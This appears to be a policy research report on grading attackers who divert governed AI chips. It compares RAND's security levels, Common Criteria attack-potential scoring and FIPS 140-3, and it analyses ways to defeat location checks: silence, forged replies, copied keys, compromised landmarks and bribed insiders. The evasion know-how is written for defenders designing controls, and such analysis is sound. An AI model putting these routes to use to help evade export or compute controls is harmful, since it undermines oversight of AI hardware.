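One person working for four years puts in about 208 person-weeks, as much as ten people over about five months. An OC2 attacker, who works alone, therefore matches the labour of an OC3 team. The table shows this calculation for four grades, with "several days" taken as one week, "several weeks" as six weeks, and "several months" as about five months.

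| Grade | People | Person-weeks within the grade's time limit | Person-weeks over four years | Budget per person-week over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | 1 | 208 | $5 |
| OC2 | 1 | 6 | 208 | $48 |
| OC3 | 10 | 208 | 2,080 | $480 |
| OC4 | 100 | 5,200 | 20,800 | $480 |

OC1 and OC2 end up with the same amount of labour because each is one person. The extra time matters much less at OC5, where operations already last for years.

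But an OC3 team also has $1 million and ten experienced professionals who can divide the work. The OC2 attacker has $10,000, or $48 a week over four years, so the project is only realistic for someone who doesn't need a wage from it. A determined person would learn a lot from four years of practice but still couldn't afford a well-equipped laboratory.

An attacker who owns a chip may gain more by waiting for better tools than by working on it now. O'Gara and colleagues report that scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter a chip after manufacture, are getting cheaper. Methods for inferring secrets from a chip's power use or emissions are also improving. New chips are becoming harder to attack in some ways, because they have smaller features and more layers of metal, but a chip that Nvidia sold in 2026 will still have its 2026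 protections when attackers have 2030 tools.

Meanwhile, the chip is losing value. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the last decade. If this continues, a cluster that could handle the largest run when new could supply less than 1/256 of what the largest run needed four years later. A state that wants to compete at the frontier can't wait that long.

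The loss is smaller for an attacker who wants a particular capability rather than the frontier. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given capability about every eight months, as they did between 2012 and 2023, there would be six halvings in four years. The old cluster could then do what would have taken 64 times as many of the same chips at the start. Keeping the chips for years therefore helps patient attackers with modest aims the most.

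Location checks can impose a much earlier deadline. If a chip is supposed to report every day, the verifier can notice within a day that it has left the approved site, unless the diverter can already forge the reply. A careful diverter would develop the attack on other chips before moving the shipment.

### Detection

RAND's scores account for whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks. Many of its recommended defences raise the attacker's risk of being caught. Companies log sensitive interactions with the weights, look for unusual behaviour and, at SL3, set up honeypots, decoys that expose intruders. Nobody monitors a diverter's private laboratory, so the attacker can fail as often as the supply of chips allows, and fear of discovery does little to deter an attack.

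A chip designer can still make failed tampering expensive. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that respond to tampering by deleting the key they need to start up, blowing internal fuses, or igniting a thin layer of reactive particles that destroys the circuits. The attacker would then lose a chip with each failed attempt. An organisation with thousands of chips might accept that loss, but an OC2 attacker might not be able to afford a replacement. However, false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips even if they are rare for any one chip, so manufacturers have a reason not to make the sensors too sensitive.

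The attacker can work unseen in a laboratory but must send the forged replies to landmark servers, where the verifier can store them and compare them over time. IAPS notes that a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time may mean somebody has moved it, although an ordinary network change can look the same. It also cites an experiment in which attackers slowed their replies to shift a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Slowing replies would not defeat a check that requires a fast reply from an allowed country, but the experiment suggests that some manipulated replies may look normal to a verifier.

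A thief who copies model weights has to succeed only once, while a diverter who pretends that a chip is in Singapore has to pass every check for as long as the pretence matters. If each daily check had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the diverter, the chance of exposure over four years would be 77% (1 − 0.999¹⁴⁶¹). This estimate is more relevant to a diverter who constantly manipulates network delays than to one who has copied a device key, because the copied key may pass every check in the same way.

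Private possession therefore helps the attacker while they are developing the attack, and repeated checks help the defender once the attack is in use.

### Repairs

An AI company that discovers a weakness can patch its servers and replace any keys that a thief may have seen. RAND expects software updates to become more frequent from SL1 to SL3, and asks for a funded rapid-response plan starting at SL2. A chipmaker can't patch a chip or replace its keys if the owner won't cooperate.

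Some parts of a chip can't be changed after manufacture. In the licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a chip only works with a digital licence that the provider has signed. The chip checks the signature using the provider's public key, which is stored in memory that nobody can modify. An attacker therefore can't substitute their own key, but the provider also can't replace the public key in existing chips if a thief obtains the matching private key.

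Firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip, is easier to change. IAPS thinks Nvidia and AMD could probably use a firmware update to add location verification to the security modules already in their chips, but the owner can refuse to install it. The verifier can put some pressure on owners by rejecting any chip whose attestation reports an outdated version. This works only if the owner wants to keep passing the checks and nobody has extracted the device key, so it has no effect on an owner who has stopped responding.

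Adding new hardware to old chips is harder still. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a security device that could be installed alongside an existing chip, but installing it requires temporary physical access. The verifier would first have to find the chips through self-reporting, intelligence work or whistleblowers. According to the paper, this is less reliable than building protection into new chips at the factory, and existing chips are probably not secure enough to attest to their own location against the most capable states, partly because they don't seem to have been tested extremely rigorously.

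A flaw in the hardware is therefore likely to remain for the rest of the chip's life, which is a large advantage for the attacker. The defender can still update everything on its own side of the exchange. The operator of the landmarks can require faster replies or add more servers without the owner's permission. The verifier can also stop accepting a device key if it learns that somebody has copied it. IAPS describes a similar system for mobile phones, in which networks check each handset's identification number against a list of stolen ones and refuse to register a match.

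### Home soil

In scoring states, RAND mostly assumes that a foreign intelligence service is trying to take the weights secretly. It treats attacks by a company's own government as a harder case, but that case is the normal one for a chip in China. The device is within reach of the state that may want to open it, and American officials who want to inspect it would have to do so in a foreign country.

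If local authorities in China have no interest in enforcing American export law, a private company there gets something like the legal cover that RAND lists among the state resources of OC4, even when the government has nothing to do with the operation. The company still doesn't have a hundred people or $10 million, so legal cover alone shouldn't move it up to OC4. It is better described as an OC3 operation, or a weaker one, with one unusual advantage.

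A government that does take part may not need to hide it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that stop working without a valid licence. Its more ambitious threat model is a state that openly tries to unlock the chips it holds. Evidence of tampering does little to deter such an attacker, though the defender may still be able to use it to identify which chips to stop trusting.

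The advantage applies where the chip ends up. The people who order and forward the chips often work in other countries, where the police may cooperate with the United States. The same diverter can therefore be at risk while smuggling the chips but fairly safe once they reach the laboratory.

### Silence and false replies

Unlike a weight thief, who wants to copy a secret, a diverter mainly wants to use the chip. Copying the device key can help, but it isn't always necessary, because there are two different ways to deal with a location check.

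The diverter can stop the chip from replying by blocking the landmark's messages or disconnecting the chip from the internet. This takes almost no skill or money. It would score 5 for every grade of attacker on RAND's scale, so by RAND's rule a defence against it belongs at SL1. Tamper resistance would not help, because the attacker leaves the chip untouched. The defender needs a register of which chips should be reporting, and some consequence when one stops.

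The alternative, a false reply that makes a chip in China appear to be in an allowed country, does require capacity. The diverter may have to extract a device key or find a network connection that is faster than the verifier expects. IAPS estimates that a dark-fibre line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km apart, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. At the lower price, an OC2 budget would last less than six weeks. Four years would cost about $370,000 to $5.6 million, which requires an OC3 or OC4 budget. The cost could be negligible for an organisation that already leases such a line, as IAPS thinks many potential adversaries do.

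A diverter's choice of method probably depends on whether they need to buy more chips. A reseller who wants another shipment next year has to keep the chipmaker satisfied, so they may need to send false replies. A buyer who already has enough chips can let them stop responding and leave a shell company to answer questions.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a restricted location if its reply is too slow to rule that out. This assumption is less safe when a chip doesn't reply at all, because honest owners' chips may be broken, in storage, or in data centres that have no internet connection for security reasons. RAND recommends an isolated network for weights at SL5, so an AI company that follows this advice could appear to have diverted its chips. O'Gara and colleagues list this conflict as an open question.

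A missed check is weaker evidence of diversion if honest owners' chips often miss checks too. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 registered chips have been diverted to China and do not reply. If 5% of the other 99,000 also fail to give a satisfactory reply, 5,950 chips are suspicious, and about one in six of them is diverted. If half of the others fail, the proportion drops to about one in fifty. A strict test could plausibly fail that many honest chips. IAPS found from some experimentation that more than 50% of honest replies might be too slow if the verifier based its limit on the speed of light in a vacuum. Better-placed landmarks and better calibration should reduce the problem.

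A stolen phone is less useful without a mobile network, but an AI chip can train models without ever contacting a landmark. The most direct way to discourage owners from keeping chips silent is to make the chips depend on the location check to work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers chips that operate only if they can verify that they are near a trusted landmark. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a licensing scheme in which each licence allows a certain amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows down until the owner obtains another licence.

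A diverter who blocked the messages would then lose the use of the chip, and would have to attack the hardware to keep using it. The diverter might interfere with the meter that counts the computation, or find a route through the chip that avoids the licence check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading the check over many separate security blocks, so that an attacker would have to disrupt thousands of circuits. The designers would also audit the layout to make sure that every route passes through several blocks.

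IAPS notes that a chip with such a lock may need a reliable internal clock to know how long ago it last verified its location. An honest owner with an isolated data centre would also need another way to renew permission. Since the Chip Security Act would not let the government switch chips off, ignoring location checks will probably remain the easiest option for any diverter who doesn't mind attracting suspicion.

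### The targets that stay with the defender

A location check also relies on keys, people and servers that the diverter doesn't own. To attack these, the diverter has to get into somebody else's organisation, so the weight-security scale fits these attacks much better.

The scale most closely fits theft of the chipmaker's signing keys, which are used to certify the device keys in individual chips. Anyone who copied a signing key could certify their own device key and make an ordinary computer in Singapore pass as a genuine GPU. Anyone who stole the licence provider's private key could write valid licences. RAND's list of attack vectors already includes obtaining secret material that undermines a protocol, and the chipmaker can use the five security levels to decide which attackers its keys should be safe from.

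A scale for chip diversion would still have to adapt the defences. A limit on how fast data can leave the building helps protect a large file of weights, but it would hardly slow the theft of a signing key, which takes up a few kilobytes at most. However, the chipmaker can keep the key in a hardware security module. The defender then has the device, and an attacker has to reach it before trying to open it, as RAND's score for hardware penetration assumes.

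The chipmaker's staff are another conventional target. RAND gives OC3 a 4 for bribes and cooperation, so a criminal group that can't open a chip may well find an employee to sign dishonest firmware or mark a diverted chip as scrapped in the register. RAND's SL3 measures against insiders, such as requiring more than one person to authorise a sensitive action, apply directly here. The chipmaker also has to consider outsiders with privileged roles. O'Gara and colleagues mention internet service providers, whose collusion could make it easier to manipulate reply times, and the same concern applies to auditors who inspect buyers' sites.

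The landmarks are ordinary servers in data centres. IAPS recommends restricting them to the programs they need and keeping them in locked racks, because an attacker who controls one can report false timings. It cites research in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks could move a device's estimated location by about 700 km.

An attacker may need to control only one landmark to defeat the simpler test of whether a chip is outside China. A fast reply to one landmark in an allowed place clears the chip, even if its replies to the others are slow. An attacker who controlled the Singapore landmark could therefore clear chips in Shenzhen. The verifier could require fast replies to two or more landmarks under separate control, but more honest owners' chips would then fail the test. Extra servers are cheap. On IAPS's tentative figures, fifty of them would cost at most $150,000 to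 set up and $325,000 a year to run.

An attacker could also flood the landmarks with traffic so that no chip can complete the check, or tamper with the landmarks' clocks. RAND's definitions of people, skill and money also apply to these attacks, but someone would have to make new estimates of the chances of success, as with sabotage.

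## How do hardware-security schemes grade an attacker who holds the device?

Banks that issue payment cards give a security device to millions of customers, some of whom may want to break it. For decades, makers of smartcards, payment terminals and cryptographic hardware have therefore planned for an attacker who owns the device and works on it in private. To grade this threat, IBM divided attackers into classes, laboratories working under Common Criteria score the effort an attack takes, and the American standard FIPS 140-3 grades the device itself.

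### IBM's three classes of attacker

Abraham, Dolan, Double and Stevens set out IBM's classes in *Transaction Security System* (1991), a paper about the company's cryptographic hardware:

- Class I, clever outsiders, may be very intelligent but often don't know the system well. Their equipment is only moderately sophisticated, and they tend to look for a weakness that already exists.
- Class II, knowledgeable insiders, have specialised training and experience. They understand parts of the system, could reach most of it, and often have advanced instruments.
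- Class III, funded organisations, can put together a team of specialists with complementary skills, study the system in depth and use the best tools there are. They may recruit Class II insiders.

The classes contain no figures for staff, money or time, and the top one is vague. Class III covers funded organisations, from a criminal group with a good laboratory to a superpower's intelligence agency, so most OC3, OC4 and OC5 operations would fall into it.

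However, IBM treated knowledge of the particular system as a separate resource. Suppose an engineer who designed part of a GPU's security module later joins a diverter's laboratory. She would count as one more experienced professional under RAND's definitions, but IBM would put her in Class II because she has knowledge that ten capable hackers might need months to reconstruct.

Both scales place insiders in the middle. IBM based this on what insiders know and can access, and RAND on how much it costs to stop them.

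### Attack potential under Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. A laboratory tries to break the product, and a certification body reviews the results before issuing a certificate. For smartcards, the laboratory gives each attack a score called its attack potential, which measures the total effort the attack takes.

The method comes from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), guidance that European certification bodies share. The European Union's certification scheme uses a version published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The points below come from the February 2025 draft of version 2. ENISA's download page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024),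 lists a final version 2 dated 16 December 2025, and May 2026 slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, give the same thresholds.

Evaluators add up points for six factors:

- Elapsed time is how long the attack takes.
- Expertise runs from laymen to experts. A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure and work from a tool's manual, while an expert can devise new attacks or operate equipment that takes long training. "Multiple expert" means that the attack needs experts in clearly different fields, such as cryptography and reverse engineering.
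- Knowledge refers to the most closely guarded information that the attack requires. Restricted information is available under a non-disclosure agreement, and only a few individuals at the manufacturer know anything in the "critical+" category.
- Access is the number of devices the attacker needs, including those destroyed along the way.
- Equipment depends mainly on the purchase price of the tools. Standard tools cost up to €10,000, specialised ones €10,000 to €200,000, and bespoke ones more than that.
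- Open samples are practice devices on which some protections are off. Samples with known secrets, such as a key the attacker already knows, belong to the same factor.

The table gives separate points for finding an attack and for repeating it on another device.

| Factor | Points for finding | Points for repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour 0; under a day 1; under a week 2; under a month 3; over a month 5; over four months 6 | under an hour 0; under a day 3; under a week 4; under a month 6; over a month 8; over four months 10 |
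| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 2; expert 5; multiple expert 7 | layman 0; proficient 2; expert 4; multiple expert 6 |
| Knowledge of the device | public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 4; critical 6; critical+ 9 | public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 3; critical 5; critical+ not practical |
| Access (devices needed) | fewer than 10: 0; fewer than 30: 1; fewer than 100: 2; more than 100: 3 | fewer than 10: 0; fewer than 30: 2; fewer than 100: 4; more than 100: 6 |
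| Equipment | none 0; standard 1; specialised 3; bespoke 5; multiple bespoke 7 | none 0; standard 2; specialised 4; bespoke 6; multiple bespoke 8 |
| Open samples or known secrets | public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 | not applicable |

The score for more than four months is an exception, which evaluators may use only if they can extrapolate from solid measurements. If any factor makes the attack impractical, the attack counts as High whatever the other points are. Otherwise the total determines the rating:

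| Attackers the device can resist | Total points |
|---|---|
| High | 31 or more |
| Moderate | 25–30 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 21–24 |
| Basic | 16–20 |
| No rating | 0–15 |

A card's rating gives the strongest level of attacker it resists. If the easiest attack on a card scores 27, the card resists attackers of moderate potential, and anyone who carries out that attack must have more than moderate potential. CENELEC's *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for tamper-resistant chips, links the top two ratings to the certificate labels AVA_VAN.4 for moderate and AVA_VAN.5 for high.

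### Finding an attack and repeating it

The general Common Criteria method gives one score to the whole attack. The smartcard guidance scores finding the attack separately from repeating it, because an attack that took a laboratory months to find may take someone else an afternoon once somebody has published a script.

Finding an attack, which the guidance calls identification, includes building the equipment and demonstrating that the attack works, and ends with step-by-step instructions. Repeating the attack, called exploitation, means using those instructions on another device of the same type. Evaluators assume that a different person does this and has everything the discoverer wrote down. ENISA calls this assumption a worst case, since rival criminal groups might not share their methods.

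The same amount of time usually scores more points for repeating an attack than for finding it. Two or three weeks of work scores 3 if the attacker does it once to find the attack, but 6 if each new device takes that long. This makes sense for a card issuer, which can tolerate a difficult attack on one card more easily than a quick attack on all of them.

The guidance awards no points for repeating an attack if whoever discovers it obtains a master key that every device shares. This is a class break, in which one success works on every device of the type. If each device has its own key, the attacker may have to start again on each one, which is a per-device break. The distinction is central to location verification, where a diverter might copy one GPU's device key or steal something that works for the whole product line.

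The guidance also links the time available to an attacker to how the defender handles a compromised key. If a card has only its own key and the issuer cancels that key within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week comes too late, but an attack on a card that contains a key for the entire system may still be worthwhile after a year. ENISA suggests three to five years as a general worst case, roughly how long a card generation stays in use. That is close to the four years assumed earlier for a diverted chip, though a verifier who promptly cancels the keys of missing chips could shorten the attacker's time.

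A device's rating can also fall without any change to the device. Once the certification bodies decide that a new kind of attack is well established, evaluators stop counting the time and expertise that went into inventing it.

### An invented attack on an AI chip

Suppose a small firm in Shenzhen wants to copy the device key from an accelerator it owns. The firm, the chip and all the figures are invented. Four people, one of them an expert, spend three months working out how to copy the key. They rely on documents that the chipmaker releases only under a non-disclosure agreement. They use up 25 chips, and their main tool costs $150,000. Once they have written down the procedure, a proficient technician with the same tool can copy the key from another chip in four days.

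| Factor | Finding the attack | Points | Repeating it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three months | 5 | Four days | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge | Restricted | 2 | Already in the instructions | 0 |
| Access | 25 chips | 1 | One chip | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Open samples | None | 0 | Not applicable | – |
| Total | | 16 | | 10 |

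The attack scores 26 points. If it is the easiest one available, the chip resists attackers of moderate potential, and the firm's potential is above moderate.

Grading the firm on RAND's scale requires its costs instead. Assuming a round $25,000 per chip, the 25 chips cost $625,000. The tool and $100,000 for pay and premises bring the total to $875,000. The firm uses four people, three months and less than $1 million, which makes this an OC3 operation.

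RAND gives OC3 a score of 1 against protected hardware, meaning at most a 20% chance of success, yet the OC3 firm in this invented case defeats a chip with the second-highest rating. The case can't show that RAND's score is wrong. But it would be a mistake for a regulator who wanted protection against OC3 to ask for resistance to moderate attackers just because both grades are in the middle of their scales.

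The two scales would diverge further if the firm had found a master key shared by all chips of the type. The 10 points for repetition would disappear, lowering the total to 16 and the chip's rating to Basic. The firm would still be at OC3, with the same people and the same costs.

If a hundred people find the original attack in three weeks, the points for time fall from 5 to 3, which lowers the total to 24 and the rating to Enhanced-Basic. The points table has no row for headcount, so a large team that finishes quickly can make an attack look easier. On RAND's scale the attack would rank higher, because a hundred-person operation is OC4.

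A better-protected chip could raise both grades. If the attack needed bespoke equipment and two weeks for each further chip, the attack would score 32, and the chip would resist attackers of high potential. A $500,000 tool would raise the firm's costs to $1.225 million, just above the OC3 ceiling, though renting time on one could bring them back down. ENISA likewise lets evaluators reconsider whether a tool is bespoke if attackers can rent it.

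### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

A cryptographic module is a device or program that stores keys and uses them to encrypt or sign data. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive unclassified information need modules that meet *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), known as FIPS 140-3. NIST, the American standards institute that published it, runs the validation programme with Canada, and accredited laboratories test the modules.

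FIPS 140-3 has four security levels across eleven areas, including physical protection, software and key management. Most of the detailed requirements are in the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. The table shows three of the areas, based on a summary by the testing company atsec (2019).

| Level | Physical security | Attacks that don't open the device, such as measuring its power use | Operator's identity |
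|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Documentation of any countermeasures | Separate roles, no authentication required |
| 2 | Tamper evidence and an opaque covering | Documentation of any countermeasures | Authentication by role or by individual |
| 3 | Tamper detection and response on covers and doors; a strong enclosure or coating; protection from direct probing | Testing of countermeasures | Authentication of the individual |
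| 4 | A tamper-detecting and responding envelope; protection against abnormal conditions and induced faults | Testing of countermeasures | Multi-factor authentication |

An everyday example is Kingston's IronKey Keypad 200, an encrypted USB drive. FutureFive New Zealand's *Kingston gains FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for IronKey USBs* (2026) reports that the drive reached FIPS 140-3 Level 3 in January 2026. A thief who finds the drive has full possession of it, much as a diverter does of a chip. The cases differ because the drive's legitimate owner chose the protection and wants it to work.

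The levels don't correspond to particular attackers. NIST mentions hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of adversaries, but does not assign them to levels. A laboratory checks that the module meets the requirements of its level, such as a strong enclosure at Level 3. It does not estimate how many people or how much money it would take to break through, so two Level 3 products may differ considerably in how hard they are to break. NIST warns that conformity alone is not enough to make a module secure.

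The tamper evidence required at Level 2 adds little for a diverted chip that no inspector will see. Requirements for authenticating the operator don't help much either, because the diverter is the operator. NIST makes the operator responsible for checking that the module is secure enough for the owner of the protected information, so with a diverted chip that check would fall to the attacker. Levels 3 and 4 are more relevant because the device itself reacts to an intrusion.

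FIPS 140-3 fits the hardware security module that holds the chipmaker's signing keys much better, because that module's operator and defender are on the same side.

The standard is in the middle of two transitions. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving validations under the older FIPS 140-2 to a historical list, which agencies should not use for purchasing. The 2019 standard is based on the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, and a new edition came out in February 2025. The new edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), keeps the four levels and the eleven areas, and defines attestation in terms that would fit an AI chip.

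### What each approach measures

RAND's OC definitions describe an attacker's computers and networks but not their laboratory equipment, which matters much more when the target is a chip on a bench than when it is a remote server. The price bands in the smartcard guidance can be used to estimate what equipment each attacker could buy. An OC2 attacker's whole budget of $10,000 would buy roughly one good standard tool. An OC3 team could afford several specialised tools or perhaps a bespoke one, and an OC4 operation could equip a whole laboratory.

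These prices may overestimate how difficult it is to get equipment in a country with a large semiconductor industry, because chip manufacturers use some of the same tools to investigate failures in their own products. ENISA says that manufacturers control most of the second-hand market, but accepts that university laboratories may have such equipment. It expects skilled operators to be harder to find than the machines, though a diverter with contacts at a chip factory might find both.

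RAND's definitions also omit practice devices. Besides practicing on spare copies of the chip and ruining them, a diverter may be able to learn from what the guidance calls a sibling product, a device already on sale that shares features with the target but has fewer protections. For an AI accelerator, this might be a cheaper graphics card with a similar security module.

Practice devices called open samples give evaluators an advantage, so under the guidance, evaluators who used them score the attack twice. One score assumes an attacker without the samples, and the other adds points for how hard they are to obtain. The lower total usually counts, but there are exceptions when the attack would be impractical without the samples.

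RAND's scale includes factors that the hardware schemes were never meant to cover. Attack potential has no points for legal protection from a government or the ability to intercept communications, and it does not account for the fear of arrest.

The guidance covers bribery only in part. It allows for an attacker who colludes with an employee, or steals, to obtain secret documents or open samples, and it gives more points for better-guarded ones. But a diverter who bribes the chipmaker's staff to falsify records can avoid the hardware attack altogether, and the points table has no useful score for that.

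Supply-chain access is difficult to include for a similar reason. The calculation concerns a finished device that the attacker buys or otherwise obtains. Someone who alters the design before manufacture, or takes the keys while the factory is installing them, does not have to get past the finished device's defences. Common Criteria addresses these risks through separate checks on the manufacturer's sites, so a chip's attack-potential rating does not cover its whole supply chain.

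The points for repetition are also limited, because they cover only the effort of attacking one more device. A diverter with ten thousand chips would need to work out separately how much effort it takes to repeat the attack ten thousand times.

### From a smartcard to a liquid-cooled accelerator

A smartcard's certificate applies only to the product the laboratory tested, not to an AI accelerator. It might still be relevant if the part that protects the accelerator's device key is small and similar to a smartcard. Secure elements are protected processors that typically store keys or other sensitive data, and they can be separate chips or part of a larger one. A regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) describes them as designed to reach at least AVA_VAN.4.

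A chipmaker could therefore put a strong secure element in its accelerator. The certificate would support the claim that the key is hard to extract, but it wouldn't show that the accelerator's thousands of computing cores stop working when the secure element signals them to, or that a diverter can't bypass the secure element. If the secure element is a separate chip on the circuit board, a diverter might be able to remove it and leave it in Singapore while the accelerator goes to Shenzhen. Putting it inside the accelerator makes this much harder, but the new surroundings could change how it behaves under attack, so a laboratory would probably have to test it again.

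Heat is the most obvious difference. A Level 4 envelope around an accelerator would have to let the cooling liquid through. Smartcards also have sensors for unusual temperature, voltage or clock frequency. An accelerator's temperature and power use may change sharply whenever a training run starts or stops, so its sensors may need wider limits, which would let an attacker alter these conditions more without being detected.

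The size of an accelerator can also help the defender. ENISA notes that power-saving features and caches make a chip's timing unpredictable, which can spoil some measurements. Evaluators can ask for samples with these features turned off, but a diverter would have to cope with them. The guidance also allows up to six extra points for a package that is very difficult to remove without destroying the chip, if the manufacturer includes the package in the evaluation.

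The cost of practice devices changes even more. Smartcards are cheap, so the guidance gives only 3 points for using more than a hundred of them to find an attack. A hundred accelerators at $25,000 each cost $2.5 million, more than an OC3 team's whole budget. But the guidance also gives 3 points for a specialised tool, which may cost as little as €10,000.

The guidance sets limits above which it considers the number of samples impractical. If *n* is the number of devices the manufacturer expects to build, the limit for finding an attack is *n* / (1 + (log *n*)²) or 2,000, whichever is lower. The limit for repeating it is *n* / (1 + (log *n*)³) or 500, again whichever is lower. A production run of 20,000 gives limits of 1,025 and 248 devices. For a million accelerators, the caps of 2,000 and 500 apply, and at the assumed price those quantities would cost $50 million and $12.5 million. Most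 diverters couldn't afford anywhere near that many devices, so an accelerator version of the table would need to assign more points at much lower device counts.

The amount of testing is also a concern. ENISA expects testing a new smartcard chip to take one person about three months, depending on the chip's complexity. An OC3 team at full strength can put in about sixteen times as much work within RAND's time limit, and more if it keeps the chips for years. The laboratory partly makes up for this because it has design documents and open samples, and can estimate how long an attack would take without finishing it. But the three months that are enough for a smartcard chip may not be enough for an accelerator, which has many more components and ways in.

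Other certification schemes suggest that the factors can transfer to other hardware, even if the point values can't. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) covers larger equipment with a protective enclosure, such as payment terminals. It keeps the distinction between finding an attack and repeating it, and also considers access per unit and the window of opportunity for the attack. An AI server in a sealed enclosure resembles this equipment more than a bank card. PSA Certified (2025), a scheme for the chips in connected devices, also scores attacks by time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment.

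FIPS testing is also open to large, complicated chips. On 28 November 2026, NIST's list of modules under test included AMD's Versal ACAP, which combines processors with programmable circuits. The listing doesn't show which parts of the chip the laboratory is testing, and being listed doesn't mean the module has been validated.

Some evidence about larger processors comes from outside the certification schemes. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported that someone with physical access could defeat the attestation of some current server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Intel and AMD maintained that their protections are not meant to stop physical attacks. An OC1 attacker could afford the equipment, but academic specialists discovered the attack, so the low price is better evidence about who could repeat it than about who could have discovered it.

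## What attacker tiers have been proposed for governed AI chips?

A governed AI chip has built-in functions that report how or where someone is using it, or that restrict its use, such as location verification or a licence that the owner has to renew. Researchers who propose these chips expect some owners to attack them, and several have sorted the likely attackers into tiers. Most of them were considering other uses besides export controls, including limits on large training runs and treaties between rival states, which affects how well their tiers fit people who divert chips.

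### Ansari's three types of actor

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules through AI hardware. Ansari objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a property that a chip either has or lacks, because the protection a chip needs depends on who is attacking it. The paper distinguishes three kinds of actor:

- Commercial actors want to avoid the cost of a licence or a duty to report. They mostly look for logical weaknesses. They might alter badly protected firmware, rearrange a workload so that monitoring software doesn't recognise it as AI training, or exploit a mistake in how the chip checks its licence.
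- Well-resourced non-state actors work in countries that tolerate them. They can physically attack selected chips with tools that are on the market. For example, they might recover a key by measuring a chip's power use, or disturb the voltage while the chip is checking its licence.
- States have access to the kind of laboratory that chipmakers use to find out why a chip failed. They can edit circuits with an ion beam, put probes on internal wires, or reverse-engineer the whole design.

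Ansari thinks current techniques can in principle deal with commercial actors. These include signed firmware and secure boot, which prevents a chip from starting with software that lacks a valid signature. The H100 already has both in some form. Protection against commercial and non-state actors only has to make circumvention more expensive than compliance. Against states, Ansari asks only that an attack leave evidence that someone can detect later.

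The cost test suits a company that could comply by paying a fee or filing a report. A diverter's customer can comply only by doing without the chips. If that would cost the customer $5 million in lost business, protection that costs $1 million to defeat won't deter them, though it might be more than enough to protect a $100,000 licence fee. The same chip could therefore pass Ansari's test in a domestic licensing scheme and fail it under an export ban.

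The defences against commercial actors may also be weaker than they look. Ansari notes that flaws have repeatedly been found in SGX, Intel's system for running code in a protected part of a processor. Attack potential is scored separately for finding an attack and for repeating it, but Ansari's tiers don't account for a company that only has to repeat a published attack.

Ansari's main concern about non-state attackers is whether small security circuits can resist them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of security blocks, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ansari doubts that a block this small has enough room for protection against power measurements and glitches, which takes up considerable space in smartcards and payment terminals.

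The transistor count alone doesn't seem to rule out tripling the size of every block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, and tripling their size would bring that to 1.5%. The extra power use and design effort could be harder to accommodate. The blocks would also remain scattered across the chip, whereas an enclosure lets designers concentrate the protection in one place. Ansari prefers an enclosure for international verification for this reason, although it creates a single point of failure.

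Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a state planting a backdoor during design, manufacture or packaging, which would affect a whole production run. Planting one requires access to the supply chain before the sale, which most diverters don't have because they buy finished products.

### Fear of discovery in the CNAS and IAPS reports

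The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, had already proposed a different division. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers, distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. The names suggest a scale of how willing attackers are to be caught, but the definitions also include how much they will spend. IAPS adopted the three categories for its work on location verification and added examples and the protection it thought each one required:

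| Category | Willingness to spend on attacks | Attitude to discovery | IAPS's examples | Protection required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Low | Very averse | US technology companies | Basic security measures |
| Covertly adversarial | Substantial | Want to avoid it | International shell companies; companies with suspicious ties to adversarial governments, such as Huawei or Russia's VK | Exceptionally secure software or hardware |
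| Openly adversarial | Very high | Indifferent | Rogue states and their intelligence agencies | Provably secure software or hardware |

IAPS associates the minimally adversarial category with domestic regulation and the covertly adversarial category with export controls on large international companies. It reserves the openly adversarial category for treaties and the harder export-control cases, where other forms of deterrence have failed.

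For minimally adversarial companies, the threat of punishment makes up for weak technology. IAPS points out that most research on measuring location by signal delay assumes roughly this kind of opponent, such as a cloud provider that breaks its contract by moving customers' data to a cheaper country. Good results against such a provider are weak evidence that a method would work against a smuggler who has planned for it.

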